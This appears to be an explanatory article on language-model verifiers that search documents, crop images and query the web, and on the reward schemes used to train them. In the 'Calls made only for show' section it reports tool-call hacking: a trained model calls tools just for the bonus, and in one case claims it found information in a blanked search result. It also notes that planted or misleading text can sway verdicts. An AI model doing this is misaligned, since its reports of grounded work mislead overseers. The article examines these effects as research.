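# Language model verifiers that query long documents and images: how they work and how retrieved content misleads them

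## What a verifier with query tools does, and where its verdict can go wrong

A verifier is a language model that judges whether a claim or an answer is correct, and its decision is called the verdict. For a single claim, the verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", which counts as an abstention. When the verifier compares two answers, the verdict is a preference for one of them. Developers use verdicts to check facts, to grade other AI systems and as the reward signal in training. A model trained this way learns to produce whatever the verifier approves, so it can also learn the verifier's systematic errors.

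The simplest verifier works only from the material it is given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as verdict = J(x, C), where x is the thing being judged and C is the supplied context, such as instructions or a reference text. If the decisive fact is in neither x nor C, the verifier has to rely on what it memorised in training, and its verdict can be wrong. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT checked short factual statements taken from biographies written by another model, InstructGPT. Human checkers found Wikipedia support for 42.5% of the statements. ChatGPT passed 82.1% of the statements when it saw each one alone, and 47.6% when it also had passages from Wikipedia.

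In that experiment, a fixed program ran the search for every statement. Other verifiers control the search themselves through query tools, which are functions they call to get evidence, such as page search, page opening, image cropping or web search. Either way, the verifier bases its verdict on a limited set of passages, pages or image regions, called the evidence packet. For example, in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) allowed at most eight passages and 16,000 characters per claim. In one condition, those passages came from a Wikipedia snapshot of 20.8 million passages.

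### The loop of tool calls

Most verifiers with query tools follow a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, a piece of reasoning in plain language, and then takes an action, usually a tool call. The tool's output comes back as an observation. The observation is added to everything the model has seen so far, and the next thought builds on it. In the notation of You and colleagues, the verdict is now g(s_T), a function of the state s at the final step T, and that state contains whatever the tools returned.

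An example from *ARM-Thinker* by Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) shows the loop at work. A long PDF contains a consumer complaint form, and the question asks for the zip code of the address to which people should send it. One answer gives 89104 and the other gives 89706. A model without tools, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, settles on an address in Las Vegas, describes it as the "Mail to" address, and prefers the answer with 89104. The verifier with page search proceeds like this:

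1. Thought: the two answers differ in the zip code, so the mailing address will settle the matter.
2. Tool call: a page search in the PDF for the zip code of the address.
3. Observation: pages 7, 5, 10, 14 and 13, in that order, side by side in one image.
4. Thought: page 5 gives the mailing address as Carson City, Nevada, 89706.
5. Verdict: the second answer is better.

Page 5 came second in the results, behind page 7. If the tool had returned only its best match, the verifier would have had to query again or guess. The example illustrates how the tools work, but it can't show how much they help, because it is a single case that the developers chose, and the model without tools also lacked the training that the verifier with tools had received.

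The verdict for 89706 is grounded, meaning it follows from evidence the verifier obtained and read correctly. A coin toss would also have picked 89706 half the time, so a correct verdict alone does not show grounding. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The paper's best system labelled 50.91% of the claims correctly, but its accuracy fell to 31.87% when it also had to produce the correct evidence.

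### The points of failure, in order

Had the verifier judged each answer separately, it could have erred in two directions. Accepting 89104 would be a false pass, and rejecting 89706 a false fail. Either error can start at any of six points:

1. No query made: the verifier trusts its memory or its first look at the document and never calls the search tool.
2. Wrong passage returned: the search brings back five pages, and page 5 is not among them.
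3. Right passage dropped: the search finds page 5, but the page does not make it into the final evidence packet.
4. Page misread: page 5 arrives, and the verifier takes 89706 for 89106.
5. Evidence misjudged: the verifier reads both addresses correctly but picks the wrong one as the destination for the form.
6. Source itself false: the PDF is out of date, and the office has moved.

Later steps can't make up for an early failure. If an address is on page 5 and the verifier opens page 7, it won't find the address however carefully it reads. A better search engine also won't help if the verifier misreads digits.

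A verifier with query tools may not use them. Ding and colleagues found that their base model rarely called its tools before they trained it to. When a verifier does search, it often finds nothing useful. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers to multi-step questions by hand and traced 23% of them to an empty or uninformative search. Sometimes the evidence is missing from the collection being searched. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 99 real-world claims whose human annotators had cited web pages, and the archived collections held every cited page for only 39.

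A verifier can find the evidence it needs and then leave some of it out of its final packet. Pavlíček and colleagues tested an agent that chose its own searches and selected the evidence for that packet. On 66 Wikipedia claims with known evidence, the agent found a complete set of evidence for 48 claims but included the complete set in the final packet for only 43. On a second set of 62 claims, written to be harder, it found complete evidence for 50 and included it for 42.

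A tool's wording can cause a model to misread its results. In one test in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search of a historical archive matched 4,772 documents and listed the first 20. When the output began with "Found 20 document(s)", the model told the user that there were 20. When the output gave both numbers, the model answered 4,772. A verifier that checks the answer "20" against the first output would probably pass it, because the output supports it.

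A verifier can give the wrong verdict even when its search finds the right evidence. One claim in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search returned the sentence that refutes this, and the verifier concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because the verdict had no supporting passage, an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information". The study also tested the system with very small evidence stores, where almost any search succeeds. The system made 62 errors on claims with known evidence in this condition, and in 56 of them the evidence packet contained the complete evidence.

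Errors that come from a false source are the hardest to notice, because the verifier can do every step correctly and still be wrong. Min and colleagues define their score to count statements that a chosen source supports, whether or not they are true. They examined 30 statements that human checkers had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia, and found one where Wikipedia was at fault because its article on a film producer contradicted itself about an award. One in 30 is not an error rate for Wikipedia, since the sample contains only suspect statements. Someone can also plant false text or images in a source to change the verdict.

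### What the failures cost

A short formula connects the search to the verdict. Let r be the chance that the evidence needed to settle a claim reaches the packet. Let a be the verifier's accuracy when that evidence arrives, and b its accuracy when it does not. Then

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Evidence recovery, r, is the share of claims for which the passages known to settle them reach the packet. A missing query, a wrong passage or a dropped passage lowers r, while misreading and misjudgement lower a. A false source lowers a only if someone scores the verdicts against the truth. If the answer key comes from the same source, the error doesn't show up in the score.

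The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a choice between two answers, where guessing gives 0.50.

| Case | r | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Better search | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Better judgement | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Misleading passage when the search fails | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Here, improving search by ten points raises accuracy as much as improving judgement by five points. In general, a small gain in r raises accuracy by a − b times its size, and a small gain in a raises it by r times its size. Better search therefore helps most when the verifier does badly without the evidence.

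The last row is worrying because it shows that b can fall below 0.50, the accuracy the verifier would get by guessing. A failed search usually returns something, and that content can mislead the verifier. If it gets a page with the Las Vegas address instead of page 5, it may choose 89104 almost every time, and b approaches zero. Tools can then make the verifier less accurate overall. If the same verifier scores 0.70 without tools, adding them helps only when r exceeds (0.70 − b)/(a − b), which is 0.50 when b is 0.50 and about 0.71 when b is 0.20.

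Experiments on question answering suggest that such low values of b are realistic. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models received misleading text on questions that they had answered correctly unaided. They chose the wrong option favoured by the text in 75.38% of cases when the text was false, and in 29.26% when it was true but did not apply to the question. With the true but inapplicable text, only 56.84% of their answers were correct. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models scored between 53.3% and 72.8% with the right passage. With a misleading passage, only 4.3% of the answers they gave were correct, and 59.6% repeated the false name from the passage. The models in both papers were answering questions rather than judging claims, and the text was meant to mislead them. An ordinary failed search returns some misleading pages and some that are merely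 useless, so b should usually be higher than these figures imply.

The formula is also rough, because a and b are averages over different claims, and passages that annotators didn't list are sometimes sufficient evidence too. When Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia by keyword alone, they recovered the complete listed evidence for 11 fewer claims than with a combined keyword and meaning-based search, yet accuracy was no lower. The formula doesn't apply to claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information", since there is no evidence to recover. On 34 such claims, the system was right 24 times with a tiny evidence store and 6 times with the whole of Wikipedia. With the larger store, it found pages on the right subject and usually reached a firm verdict that they did not justify.

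### How these verifiers developed

Later work on claim checking followed a 2018 dataset by Thorne and colleagues, which contains 185,445 claims and uses the three labels above. In 2022, Yao and colleagues let a language model search Wikipedia while it reasoned about such claims. This raised its accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9%, but the same method slightly lowered its score on multi-step questions. In 2023, Min and colleagues extended checking to long texts by splitting them into single facts. *SAGE* (2025) describes SAFE, a method from 2024, as sending a Google query for each fact. SAGE's own method searches repeatedly and refines its queries between rounds.

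Meanwhile, verifiers began to inspect the work of other AI agents. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues built one that finds and reads the files in a software project. When it judged one coding agent's output, it agreed with the consensus of human experts on 90.44% of requirements, compared with 60.38% for a verifier without those tools. They also gave it a memory of its past verdicts, but removed the memory because old mistakes carried over into new decisions. By 2025 the tools included page search and image cropping, as in the zip code example. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes checking an agent's claims against screenshots and separating claims that a screenshot contradicts from claims that nothing on screen supports. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) attaches its checks and evidence to each verdict so that a person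 can replay and dispute them. However, in a comparison by You and colleagues of five verifiers built around explicit checks and three that only reason, neither group was consistently better across three standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers, so they only partly test whether a verifier can find missing evidence.

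## Building and training a verifier that fetches pages and crops images

The verifier that found the zip code on page 5 is ARM-Thinker, which Ding and colleagues released in December 2025 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that takes text and images as input. Before training, this model scored lower with tools than without them, so they had to train it as well as give it tools.

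### The tools and the index

ARM-Thinker has two tools that fetch pages from a long document, one by search query and the other by page number. A crop-and-zoom tool enlarges part of an image, and 19 small programs check whether an answer follows explicit instructions.

The page search uses CLIP, a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers, with related items close together. The tool encodes the query this way and returns up to five pages whose stored entries are closest to it. According to the supplement by Ding and colleagues, the tool shrinks each page to at most 1,120 pixels on the longer side and joins the pages into one image. An A4 page at that size has about 96 pixels per inch, roughly a third of what office scanners commonly use, so small print can be hard to read even when the search finds the right page. Opening a page by number returns only that page, under the same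 size limit.

To crop an image, the verifier names the image and gives the corners of a rectangle on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. The corners (500, 0) and (1000, 500) select the top right quarter of an image of any size. The tool rejects impossible coordinates and widens any rectangle less than 28 pixels across. It can also double the size of a very small crop, which makes the pixels easier to see but adds no detail.

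The names come from an index with one list for the answers under review and another for the original image and its crops. The verifier can therefore crop an earlier crop, or run a check on the second answer, without copying anything out. If it requests an image that doesn't exist, the error message lists the available images.

The instruction checks are ordinary code that returns true or false. They count words, sentences or paragraphs, look for required keywords, or check the number of decimal places. Code counts words exactly, which language models often fail to do, but the verifier still has to choose the right check and enter the right limits. For example, one test item asks for a story of 120 to 150 words, so the verifier has to choose the word count check and enter those two numbers.

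### Training data and imitation

The verifier learns to compare answers from pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Ding and colleagues took about 40,000 examples from LLaVA-Critic, an existing collection of preferences between answers to questions about images. They included copies with the two answers swapped to make the verifier less likely to favour an answer because of its position.

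LLaVA-Critic doesn't involve tools, so the developers added examples from other datasets: about 4,000 on cropping, 1,000 on instructions and 1,000 on documents. Most of those datasets supply only a correct answer, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a related but flawed answer to go with it. The developers discarded pairs that were too similar. This method is cheap, but a verifier could learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style instead of checking the facts, because GPT-4o-mini wrote only wrong answers.

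The team then removed questions that the base model answered correctly in all five attempts. Stronger models used the tools to answer the remaining questions, and the team kept only runs with a valid format, a correct verdict and successful tool calls. The team used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate these runs. Ding and colleagues also write that ARM-Thinker acquired its tool skills through rewards, without curated demonstrations. This seems to conflict with the fine-tuning step, since the filtered runs are demonstrations of tool use.

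### The two reward formulas

Reinforcement learning followed, on about 20,000 cropping questions and 4,000 document questions. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times. Each attempt earns a reward R, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

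In the first stage, the reward is

R_tool = R_f + R_try · I(tool calls > 0)

R_f is credit for following the required format of thoughts, tool calls and a final answer. I(tool calls > 0) equals 1 if the model called any tool and 0 if it didn't, so R_try is a bonus for using tools that doesn't grow with more calls. The reward in this stage doesn't depend on whether the verdict is correct.

In the second stage, the reward R_acc depends on the verdict and on the calls:

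| Verdict | Tool calls | R_acc |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | At least one | R_f + R_try |
| Right | None successful | R_f + R_a |
| Right | At least one successful | R_f + R_a + R_succ |

R_a is the reward for a correct verdict, and R_succ is a bonus added when a correct verdict comes with a successful tool call. The formula doesn't cover a wrong verdict without a tool call, which presumably earns only R_f.

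Under the first row, the model gets a bonus for calling a tool even when its verdict is wrong. Suppose it attempts a hard question four times, gets it wrong every time, and calls a tool in two of the attempts. Under standard GRPO, the attempts with a call have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The size of R_try makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. On questions that are too hard for the model, training therefore reinforces only calling a tool, regardless of which one.

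A reasonable argument for this bonus is that a model that stops searching on hard questions will never find out that the right page would have helped. But the bonus can also teach the model to make calls just to earn it, and R_succ has a similar weakness. Ding and colleagues describe R_succ as credit for tool use that directly contributes to a correct prediction, yet the formula only requires a successful call and a correct verdict, so a verifier that already knew the answer would also earn it by opening a random page.

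For a given verdict, the model never gets a higher reward for skipping the tools than for calling one successfully. It can therefore learn to call tools less often only from questions on which some attempts succeed and others fail, and only if the attempts with tool calls fail more often than those without.

### ARMBench-VL and the weak result on documents

Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL to test verifiers that have tools. It contains 1,499 judging tasks drawn from existing benchmarks: 550 on small details in images, 460 on long documents and 489 on following instructions.

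For the images and documents, the team first removed questions with very simple answers, such as yes or no. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then expanded each correct answer into a longer response and wrote incorrect responses in a similar style and length. The team also removed items in which an incorrect response contained the correct answer. For a question about which animals appear in yellow on a dark red box, one response confidently gives the answer as fish and the other as crabs, so the verifier has to look at the box to decide. Because the same model wrote both responses, a verifier can't succeed by recognising which model wrote each one, as it might in the training data.

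The instruction tasks use real outputs from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the verifier decides whether each one meets a stated constraint. The results, in per cent correct, were:

| Model | Image details | Instructions | Long documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8 | 45.4 | 41.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 69.5 | 58.7 | 63.3 |
| ARM-Thinker | 67.6 | 73.8 | 52.4 | 64.6 |

Long documents remained ARM-Thinker's weakest task, and it trailed GPT-4o there, an older model from 2024. Each of the 460 document tasks has two possible verdicts, so guessing would score about 50%. ARM-Thinker's score of 52.4% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing, so these results give little evidence that page search works reliably.

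In Ding and colleagues' results, scores improved most on instructions, by 28.4 points, and least on documents, by 11.3, though they write that the largest gains came on long documents and fine visual detail. Documents made up only about 1,000 of the 46,000 examples for imitation and 4,000 of the 24,000 for reinforcement learning. Too few training examples, poor page search or the shrunken pages could explain the weak result on documents, but the experiments don't separate these causes.

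### How much the tools add

The central experiment tested the model before and after training, with and without tools. Its other two benchmarks, V* and HR-Bench, consist of questions about small details in high-resolution images, so on these the model answers questions instead of judging answers.

| Model | ARMBench-VL | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 46.1 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 64.6 |
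| Untrained, with tools | 44.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| Trained, no tools | 59.2 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 70.5 |
| Trained, with tools | 64.6 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 73.7 |

Tools lowered every score of the untrained model and raised every score of the trained one, ARM-Thinker. Still, most of the improvement on ARMBench-VL came from training. The score rose by 18.5 points in total, and 13.1 of those points remained when ARM-Thinker's tools were switched off. Tools added the other 5.4, though that figure may be too high because ARM-Thinker trained with tools available. A model trained on the same questions without tools might have scored above the 59.2 that ARM-Thinker scored with its tools off.

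The untrained model rarely called its tools, which explains why it gained nothing from them but not why its score on V* fell by 25 points. The extra instructions or badly formed calls may have disrupted its answers.

The choice of toolset also affects accuracy. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier from the same base model to check posts that combine an image with text. It classifies each post as real or as having false text, a manipulated image, or text that doesn't match the image. Before training, the model classified 34.3% of posts correctly without tools, 41.3% with a compact toolset from earlier work, and 26.0% with a larger set of nine tools. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, also did better with the compact set (65.2%) than with the nine tools (57.1%). But the compact set came with a fixed sequence of steps, so the number of tools may not be the only reason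 for the difference.

After training, Li and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model reached 70.4% with all nine tools. Imitating example runs for 8,000 posts brought the model to 59.6%. Imitating runs for another 2,000 posts raised it only to 59.8%, while reinforcement learning on those same 2,000 raised it to 70.4%. The tools are easier to operate than ARM-Thinker's because the model picks a tool by name and never has to write a query or place a crop. Each tool therefore always returns the same result for a given post, so the team could store the results in advance, which cut the time per training example from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds.

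### Three ways to reward a tool call

Ding and colleagues trained ARM-Thinker with three rewards to see how each affected its tool use. With a reward for accuracy and format alone, the model made about 0.7 tool calls per question and reached 77.5% accuracy. With a fixed bonus for calling a tool, it made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5%. With the conditional reward in the table of R_acc, it made about 1.12 calls, and its accuracy was the highest of the three.

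Ding and colleagues conclude that the accuracy-only reward leads to too few calls and the fixed bonus to too many. The first conclusion has more support, since the two bonus designs differ by only 0.03 calls per question. Their formulas are also very similar. If R_try and R_succ were equal, the conditional reward would match a fixed bonus except when the verdict was right and every call had failed. The number of calls under the conditional reward leveled off and then dipped slightly late in training, which they interpret as a sign that the model had learned when tools are useful. The number of calls can't show that, because it doesn't measure which calls helped.

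Rewarding accuracy alone may lead to too many tool calls as well as too few, perhaps depending on the starting model and the questions. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, trained models to answer questions about images using cropping, image search and text search. A model rewarded only for its answers and format averaged 3.11 calls per question. A model trained with their own reward, which scores individual calls, averaged 1.55 with almost the same accuracy (69.69% against 69.63%). The comparison is rough because the two models had different training data.

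Another option is to reward the model for using a tool well before rewarding its answers. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, did this with questions for which they knew where in the image the relevant object was. Their score for a crop is

score = 2·TP / (2·TP + 0.1·FP + FN)

TP is the area of the object inside the crop, FP is the extra area around it, and FN is the area of the object that the crop misses. A crop that contains the whole object plus extra area nine times the object's size scores 0.69, slightly more than the 0.67 for a crop that contains half the object and nothing else. The formula penalizes loose crops only lightly because the model can still see the object in them, whereas the model can't recover a part that was cut off.

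In the second stage of this method, the model earns credit only for its answer and format. Dong and colleagues found that the model often went back to reasoning in text alone when they combined the tool and answer rewards in a single stage. Unlike ARM-Thinker's first stage, their first stage gives little or no credit for cropping the wrong place, but someone has to supply the correct location for every training question.

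### OpenReward: learning to search for text evidence

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a verifier that compares two long written answers. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv and medical papers on PubMed. The reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) · λ · R_tool

R_EM is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_tool rewards choosing an appropriate tool, such as arXiv for a research question, and λ sets its weight. The sign term is 1 when the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, so a wrong verdict gets no reward however well the verifier searched. If every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. In that case, ARM-Thinker gives a higher reward to attempts that called a tool.

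When Hu and colleagues removed the tool bonus, the verifier stopped searching and its accuracy fell. When they gave the bonus for wrong verdicts as well as correct ones, it searched excessively. This supports the concern about ARM-Thinker's second stage, although the two systems differ in their tools and tasks. Hu and colleagues don't claim that limiting the bonus to correct verdicts eliminates the problem. A verifier can still search, ignore the results, guess correctly and get the bonus.

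The 27,000 training pairs needed no human labels. A language model wrote a question based on a document and then answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counted as the better one.

On three test sets made in the same way, OpenReward chose the intended answer 91.33% of the time. Hu and colleagues also took RM-R1, a verifier without tools built on the same base model, and trained it further on the same pairs, after which it reached 68.00%. The gap of 23 points is far larger than the 5.4 points that tools added in ARM-Thinker's evaluation, which has no such comparison with a model trained without tools.

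However, the tests suit a verifier with search unusually well. The two answers in each pair differ because one was written without a document, and the verifier can search the kind of collection that document came from. Some of the labels also look doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large general model, chose the intended answer in only 33% of the medical pairs, and in 34% when it could search. Guessing would give 50%, so the answers written without the document may often have looked better, and some may really have been better. The pairs can also contain giveaways. In one example from the paper, an answer opens with a statement that the provided information doesn't cover the topic.

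OpenReward's advantage nearly disappears on benchmarks that Hu and colleagues didn't build. On PandaLM and RewardBench, two general tests of preferences between answers, it averaged 78.54%, while RRM-7B, a verifier without search, averaged 78.14%.

Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward's verdicts to train another model. That model's average score on three question-answering benchmarks rose modestly, from 45.93% to 48.03%, compared with 47.11% when it was trained on RM-R1's verdicts.

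### Calls made only for show

ARM-Thinker and OpenReward earn credit for tool calls without any check that they used the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for the failure this can cause, in which a model makes valid calls and gives correct answers but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned. The models in that paper answer research questions rather than judge claims, but a verifier can fail in the same way. It could open page 5 of the complaint form, ignore it and choose 89706 by luck, or request a crop and not use it.

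To demonstrate the problem, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, a model trained with rewards for format and correct answers, wrote that it had found the information and continued. The model trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent, but they print only one such step for each model and don't report how often it occurred.

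Proof-of-Use gives every returned passage an identifier. After each tool call, the model must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, which passages it is relying on. Training combines three rewards.

The first reward covers citations. A step earns +1 if it pairs "yes" with a real identifier or "no" with no identifier, and −1 otherwise. This makes the model's use of evidence easier to inspect, but the model can satisfy the rule by citing any passage in the results.

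The second reward changes the evidence and measures the effect:

R_pt = s · (q′ − q)

Here q is the probability that the model calls the result helpful, and q′ is the same probability after the change. If the model's answer was "yes", the training program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and sets s to −1. A fall from 0.90 to 0.20 then gives a reward of 0.70, while a fall to 0.85 gives only 0.05. If the answer was "no", the program inserts an invented passage that looks relevant and sets s to +1, which rewards a rise in the probability. That could be risky for a verifier, because it may learn to rate any plausible passage as helpful, including planted content.

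This reward tests only whether the model can judge a passage's helpfulness, so a model could recognise a useful passage and still answer from memory. To address this, the third reward uses a separate language model to score how well the cited passages support the answer. An answer without valid citations gets zero. As the model becomes more accurate during training, the weight shifts from support to correctness.

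Ma and colleagues compared Proof-of-Use with a version of DeepResearcher that they trained on the same tools. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Proof-of-Use scored 67.2% and DeepResearcher 61.7%. Proof-of-Use was first trained to imitate runs from GPT-5, so the rewards may not account for the whole difference. But imitation alone reached only 45.5%, which suggests that the rewards contributed a lot.

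The retrained DeepResearcher used web search for 94.6% of its calls and rarely opened the pages it found. Ma and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of tool-call hacking. The pattern is weaker evidence than the test with replaced text, because a model can rely on one tool and still read what that tool returns.

Two of the other training methods also reward the use of evidence. Li and colleagues give their verifier credit for citing the right tool results, measured as the overlap between its citations and a reference list:

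overlap = items in both lists / items in either list

The verifier earns a reward for the overlap between the results it cites and a reference list, but only when it classifies the post correctly. If it cites three results and the list contains two of them and nothing else, the overlap is 2/3. Without this reward, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.1%, so checking citations can improve verdicts as well as make them easier to audit.

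Long and colleagues score what happens before and after each call. For every training question, a stronger model lists the N pieces of evidence needed, and the reward is

R = (1/N) · [(1 − λ_g) · H_info + λ_g · H_goal − λ_g · M_goal − λ_d · D_dup]

H_goal counts the pieces of evidence that the model tried to find, and H_info counts those that it correctly extracted from the results. M_goal counts calls in which the model looked for nothing on the list, and D_dup counts repeated attempts to find the same piece. The weights λ_g and λ_d control how much each part matters.

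When Long and colleagues removed H_info and the penalty for repeats, the model averaged 5.36 calls per question, and its accuracy on search questions fell from 59.44% under the full reward to 34.58%. The remaining reward credited the model for looking in the right place without checking what it found, so the model kept searching. In a separate sample of runs from the model trained with their method, a language model judged 78.8% of the calls both necessary and used, compared with 69.0% for SenseNova-MARS-8B, an earlier model with the same tools. The most common remaining fault was choosing the wrong tool.

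## Deciding when to query, when to rely on memory and when to abstain

Training can teach a verifier to call its tools, but some claims don't need a call, and for others a call makes the verifier's judgement worse. For each claim, the verifier can judge from what it memorised in training, query a source first, or abstain and leave the claim to a person.

Let e₁ be the chance of a wrong verdict from memory and e₂ the chance after a search. If a wrong verdict costs L, a search costs c and a human check costs h, the expected costs are:

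- memory: L·e₁
- search: c + L·e₂
- abstention: h

In *TALE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) compare the cost of checking an answer by web search with the cost of having a person check it. Their verifier searches the web three times per answer. With GPT-4o-mini, each verdict takes 27 seconds, uses about 5,400 tokens and costs $0.00216. They estimate that a person needs three minutes, which costs $0.75 at $15 an hour.

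If a wrong verdict costs $5 (an invented figure), abstaining is the cheapest choice only when the verifier would be wrong more than about 15% of the time both with and without search. A search pays for itself if it lowers the chance of error by at least 0.04 percentage points, so money is rarely a reason to skip one at these prices. Delay can be a reason, since a million such verdicts would take 312 days if run one after another. Another is that the verifier is sometimes more likely to be wrong with search than without it (e₂ > e₁).

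### When tools improve verdicts

TALE writes its first search query from the question alone, so the answer it is checking doesn't steer the search. It summarises the top three results, notes whether they support the answer, and writes a new query to fill the gaps. After three rounds, it accepts or rejects the answer.

Three researchers who had the reference answers checked the same answers by hand. Badshah and colleagues measured agreement with the majority of the three as

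κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to HotpotQA questions, κ was 0.375 without search and 0.701 with it. Search raised κ in all 18 combinations of verifier, answering model and question set, to between 0.413 and 0.914. The verifiers without search tended to accept too much. GPT-4o-mini passed 77% of its own HotpotQA answers from memory and 48% after searching.

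A fourth round of searching lowered performance for every answering model, possibly because redundant and irrelevant material piled up. The wording of the queries also mattered, especially on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. When TALE searched for the original question instead of writing its own queries, one measure of agreement with the human checkers fell from 0.957 to 0.844.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested tools for verifiers that compare two answers. A language model first decides which tools suit each answer, choosing from a fact checker that searches the web, a code runner and a maths checker. The system runs those tools and gives the results to the model for a final verdict. If no tool suits the answers, the system returns the verdict of a verifier without tools.

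Tools helped in many cases but not all. These are results for GPT-4o, in per cent of pairs where it chose the better answer:

| Task and prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, short prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78 | 80 |
| Hard programming problems, detailed prompt | 38 | 72 |
| RewardMATH maths problems, short prompt | 75.4 | 92.8 |
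| RewardMATH maths problems, detailed prompt | 87.9 | 92.6 |

The detailed prompt includes an instruction for the model to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. On long factual answers, this prompt alone added 15 points, and the tools added only 2 more. If the experiment had used only the short prompt, the tools would have appeared to add 18 points.

In the programming test, GPT-4 wrote all the wrong solutions, while the correct ones came from an existing dataset. Every verifier without tools scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it preferred GPT-4's style. Running the code corrected that bias, which explains the large gain on programming. The gain may be smaller where both solutions come from the same model.

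On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, verifiers with tools chose correctly only about 56% of the time, while the detailed prompt without tools did better. On simple programming tasks, GPT-4-class verifiers scored above 97% without tools, and adding tools lowered their scores by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code runner added noise.

Access to tools alone did not raise scores. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter but left out their steps for selecting tools and combining results, its scores stayed level or fell. The same happened with ARM-Thinker's base model before training. Findeis and colleagues also inspected 30 general-task verdicts that their system got wrong after using a tool. In 9 cases the tool was unsuitable. For example, the system fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the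 more accurate one over the one that refused. In 18 cases the verdict was also wrong without tools. Findeis and colleagues recommend activating each tool only for a narrow range of tasks where it is likely to help.

### When search makes a good answer worse

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured the effect of a tool on each question separately:

Δ(x) = score with the tool − score without it

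Scores run from 0 to 1, so Δ can't exceed 1 minus the score without the tool. If an answer is already perfect, a search can only waste a call or lower the score.

In one test, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, wrote short descriptions of 500 names and terms. Without search, 150 descriptions scored at least 0.9 for factual accuracy. When the model had to search, 48 of these (32%) dropped to a lower score band, and 154 of the other 350 (44%) moved to a higher one. For the term "Sky Blue", the model described the colour from memory and scored 1. When it searched, most of the results were about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and it described the club instead, scoring 0.58.

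Some of those 48 drops may be noise. A group selected for high scores usually scores a little lower when measured again, because some of its members scored high partly by luck the first time. The same effect would exaggerate the improvement among the weaker descriptions.

Averages over a whole question set avoid this problem, and they also show that searching can lower accuracy. On 314 short factual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 65% from memory and 57% when it had to search, while GPT-OSS-120B rose from 38% to 76%. Search therefore helps most when the model knows little, and can hurt a model that knows more. When GPT-5.5 chose for itself whether to search, it searched on 49% of the questions and scored 66%. With perfect hindsight, it would have reached 76% by searching on only 11%. These models were answering questions, so the size of the effect on verdicts may differ.

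Other models also chose badly when deciding whether to search. On the description task, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never searched and scored 0.70, though it scored 0.83 when it had to search every time. Llama-3.2-3B searched every time. Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict which questions a model couldn't answer well alone. For most models, the classifier predicted this better than the model's own statement of whether it needed help. Predicting whether a search would improve the answer was harder, since that also depends on what the search returns.

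### When search discourages abstention

Some questions have no answer to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions asked about something unknown, rested on a false premise or left out essential context, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

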